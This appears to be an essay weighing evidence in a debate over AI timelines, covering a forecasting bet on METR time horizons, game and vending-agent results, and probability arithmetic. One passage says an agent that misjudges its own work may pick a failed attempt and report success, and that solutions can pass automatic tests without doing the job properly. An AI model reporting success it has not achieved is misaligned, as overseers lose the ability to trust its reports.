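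Tsvi's reply separates two reasons to expect long timelines. Wyeth thinks the obstacle is agency, so how well an AI agent runs a shop is evidence for or against Wyeth's view. Tsvi thinks the obstacle is forming original ideas, which vending results don't bear on much. The rise in vending scores in 2026 therefore weakened Wyeth's view but not Tsvi's, though the earlier failures had also given Tsvi's view little support.

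### Tasks that models had not practised

Another participant thought the lesson of Claude's attempts at Pokémon was how well it had done without being trained on anything like it. The participant expected companies to add such tasks to their training soon, which would show what models could do.

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, which was a reason to expect poor results on long tasks before then. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task in about 0.6% of attempts, so a batch of 64 attempts has about a one in three chance of containing a success. At 99% per step, about 23 of the 64 attempts would succeed. Training can therefore achieve little for a long time and then work quickly. One participant also suspected that the methods of the time gave equal credit to every token in a successful attempt, which makes it hard for a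 model to learn which steps mattered.

Wyeth was not satisfied, arguing that companies sell these models as general agents, so we should test them on tasks they have not practised. He added that their training data probably included complete transcripts of people playing Pokémon. The models of 2022 had seemed to him to have decent common sense, and after talking to them he would have expected models to finish the game within three years. He concluded that their apparent competence had partly been an illusion.

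Patel's complaint in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) about teaching models one skill after another supports Wyeth here.

The usual answer is that practice at enough different tasks produces a general ability to act. In another exchange with a sceptic, a defender of short timelines expected such transfer as companies built more varied practice environments. The results of 2026 give this view some support, because the newest models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, which few companies are likely to have trained them on. But nobody outside the companies knows what the models practised in training, so we can't tell how far the ability had to transfer.

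### Excuses with a date

Wyeth's broader complaint was that people used two popular beliefs to support each other. If models seemed incapable, people said it was because the models were misaligned and did not care about the task. If models seemed aligned, people said it was because the models weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous. He also noticed that many people expected everything to happen before 2030 but dismissed each failure by saying researchers hadn't had enough years to work on it.

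If people can excuse every failure, no result will count against short timelines. But lack of training is a reasonable excuse if whoever offers it also says when it will stop applying, as several participants did.

One participant argued that reinforcement learning for agents had only started working in late 2024, so people would get their first reasonable idea of what the method could do from the models of 2026, and its limits would be clear by 2027. Wyeth asked whether this meant everything had to go right for AGI to arrive by 2027. The participant answered that he was discussing when we could judge the method, not how likely it was to succeed. Another thought it at least 50% likely that progress would be about twice as fast and the answer would be clear by early 2026. A third said they would lengthen their timelines significantly if models still played games worse than a child at the end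 of 2025. They no longer counted Pokémon, because developers had adjusted harnesses to it and a company could train on it specifically.

The 2026 date has held up best. At the end of 2025, Claude was still stuck in Pokémon Red. In 2026, it finished the game, models began winning Slay the Spire, and the best vending agents stayed coherent for a simulated year. Someone whose deadline was the end of 2025 would probably have lengthened their timelines at New Year and shortened them again by summer.

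An excuse of this kind postpones most of the evidence until after training. Suppose that failure before training has a probability of 0.9 on both views, and that success after training has a probability of 0.7 on the short view and 0.4 on the long view. The early failure then leaves the probabilities of the two views unchanged. A later success lowers the probability of the long view from 50% to 36%, while a later failure would have raised it to 67%. Anyone who excused the failures of 2025 therefore had to accept that failure after training would count for the long view, just as success would count against it.

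### What would have changed Wyeth's mind

Wyeth had also said that if he saw competent agents, he would accept short timelines with a probability of at least 75%. The participant who had objected to his examples suggested testing agents on messy software projects that would take a skilled person a week, including time spent clearing up ambiguities with whoever requested the work. Wyeth accepted an easier test, in which time horizons on realistic software tasks would only have to pass 8 to 16 hours.

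Wyeth had already offered the *AI 2027* forecasters a bet on this, and Kokotajlo eventually took the other side. Wyeth expected horizons to level off before reaching 8 hours, because longer tasks would require a model to build a detailed understanding of an unfamiliar problem.

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has the AI attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

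P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%.

The difference between the two can be large. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those figures imply that b is about 0.58, which puts the 95% horizon at about two minutes. The curve may be inaccurate that far from the middle, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a five-hour horizon can work reliably for hours without supervision.

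Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR employee, describes how much this exceeded expectations. The employee had recently forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours.

Wyeth conceded that Kokotajlo had "easily won" and wrote that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though he still gave some weight to much later dates. He also began to change his research plans. Kokotajlo was sad to have won and asked Wyeth to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly.

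Wyeth said the score was not the main reason he changed his mind. In the months after the July exchange, he still suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion produced by overfitting to benchmarks, and that METR's measurements would show this before they reached 8 hours. By late 2025, he had admitted underestimating reasoning models and wondered whether optimism had corrupted his reasoning. He moved a long way in the direction he had said he would, though "more likely than not" may be less than the 75% he had promised.

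### Whether the threshold was really passed

Wyeth could have disputed the result. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included values below his threshold. METR had few long tasks, and for many of them it had only guesses of how long humans would take. A commenter on *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* (the title gives a slightly higher figure for the same model) called the result obvious noise from a set of tasks that had become too easy. They did not believe that Opus 4.6 was that much better than Opus 4.5.

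This objection weakens the exact figure more than the general conclusion. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that METR had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. If its performance had levelled off on tasks shorter than 8 hours, it should not have been able to solve so many.

The word "realistic" in Wyeth's condition is more of a problem, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. In 2025, METR also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Reviewers examined four solutions that had passed the automatic tests and found none good enough to use as they were. Four is a tiny sample, and even if 35% of such solutions were acceptable, there would be an 18% chance of finding none among four. Still, the result shows that a solution can pass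 the tests without doing the job properly, and Wyeth could have set a stricter condition that required the job to be done properly.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen. The shorter group consisted mostly of cybersecurity problems, according to one analysis. Horizons in programming also don't reliably predict performance in other activities. Wyeth guessed that finishing Pokémon needed a horizon of around four hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, but both got stuck in Victory Road.

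These measurements have now nearly reached their limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours, the top of the range Wyeth named, are unreliable with its current tasks. About a dozen METR staff, polled informally, gave on average a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Both estimates assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable figure, which the respondents weren't sure of. The limit is a problem for forecasters as well as sceptics. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's original model relied on these horizons to predict when AI would automate coding.

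The same result meant much less to other sceptics. When Wyeth announced the bet, one replied that horizons would probably pass 8 hours by early 2026 or sooner, but was still about 80% confident that language models were not on the way to general AI. This sceptic suspected that a model can retrieve a stored template for a problem where a person would have to work out a new approach, and that the templates could keep getting bigger. Another said the trend could easily continue but would not carry over to real work.

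Suppose Wyeth's version of the long view gave a 15% chance of the horizon passing 8 hours by early 2026, and the short view gave 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3, so passing 8 hours lowers the probability of the long view from 50% to 23%. If the other sceptics' version also gave 50%, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Those sceptics deserve credit for predicting the trend better than Wyeth did. But the one who talked about templates conceded that even a horizon of more than a year might not amount to AGI. That makes the view hard to test, and Wyeth had disliked the excuses for short timelines for the same reason.

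### The weakest link

None of this settles whether AI needs to be a competent agent to automate AI research. Wyeth thought a system's agency was limited by the first task at which it fails completely. Suppose a research project has ten steps, and a model succeeds at each of the first nine 99% of the time and at the tenth 50% of the time. It will complete the project about 46% of the time. Making it perfect at the first nine steps would raise that only to 50%.

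The standard reply is that people can rearrange the work. They could do the tenth step themselves, or let the model attempt it three times and keep one that works. With three independent attempts, the tenth step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the project 80% of the time.

Like rerunning a failed vending agent, this helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, so Wyeth's point about self-verification applies here too. An agent that misjudges its own work will choose the wrong attempt and report success.

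The importance of checking also explains how someone can expect AI to do years or decades of easily checked work and still doubt that it will soon replace researchers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon of hours or days. It gives a chance of just under 30% that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028.

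In Demski's debate with Tsvi, a listener called Mateusz made a version of the weakest-link argument by comparing AI development to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness Tsvi named, but there would always be another weakness that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that developers can fail as often as they like and try again. He added that people don't have to find every fix themselves, because models can take over the search once they are good enough at the key parts of research.

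He imagined people using these models to search existing ideas about AI and quickly build the ones nobody had tried. He did not assume the models would be very creative. A professor's plan for a new kind of AI might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If the models cut that time to a few weeks, researchers could try far more plans and learn from the results.

How much a weak step slows this down depends on how much of the work it represents. If AI takes over a fraction a of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed, then

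overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If people still have to do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the other 90%. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous.

Whether AI can accelerate research is therefore a separate question from whether it can replace the best human researchers. An AI that can't do the last 10% of the work hasn't replaced them, however well it does the rest. In Demski's scenario, however, acceleration comes first and helps fix the remaining weaknesses.

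The best evidence on acceleration is METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. On the simple model above, that speedup requires AI to have taken over at least 41% of the work, even if it did its share instantly. (The model leaves out computing power, and AI may be doing extra work that nobody would have done otherwise, so the true share could be quite different.) Yet within weeks of that estimate, Andon Labs' agents lost money on all 15 of their online businesses. If the estimate is about right, AI research can speed up a good deal before agents learn to run a business.

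Wyeth only suspected that a lack of agency would "eventually" hold research back, and that may still happen. None of the six models in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and people still have to choose goals and notice when a result is wrong.

To estimate how far the failures should have moved somebody who gave the short view a 60% probability in July 2025, suppose that such failures had a probability of 0.9 on the long view. If research needs the missing ability, suppose they had a probability of 0.6 on the short view. If research doesn't need it, the short view gave no reason to expect that ability yet, so the probability was also 0.9.

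| Chance that research needs the missing ability | Likelihood ratio | Short view after the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.20 | 56% |
| 20% | 1.07 | 58% |

An observer should have lowered their estimate to even odds only if they were certain that research needs the ability. Wyeth only weakly suspected that it does.
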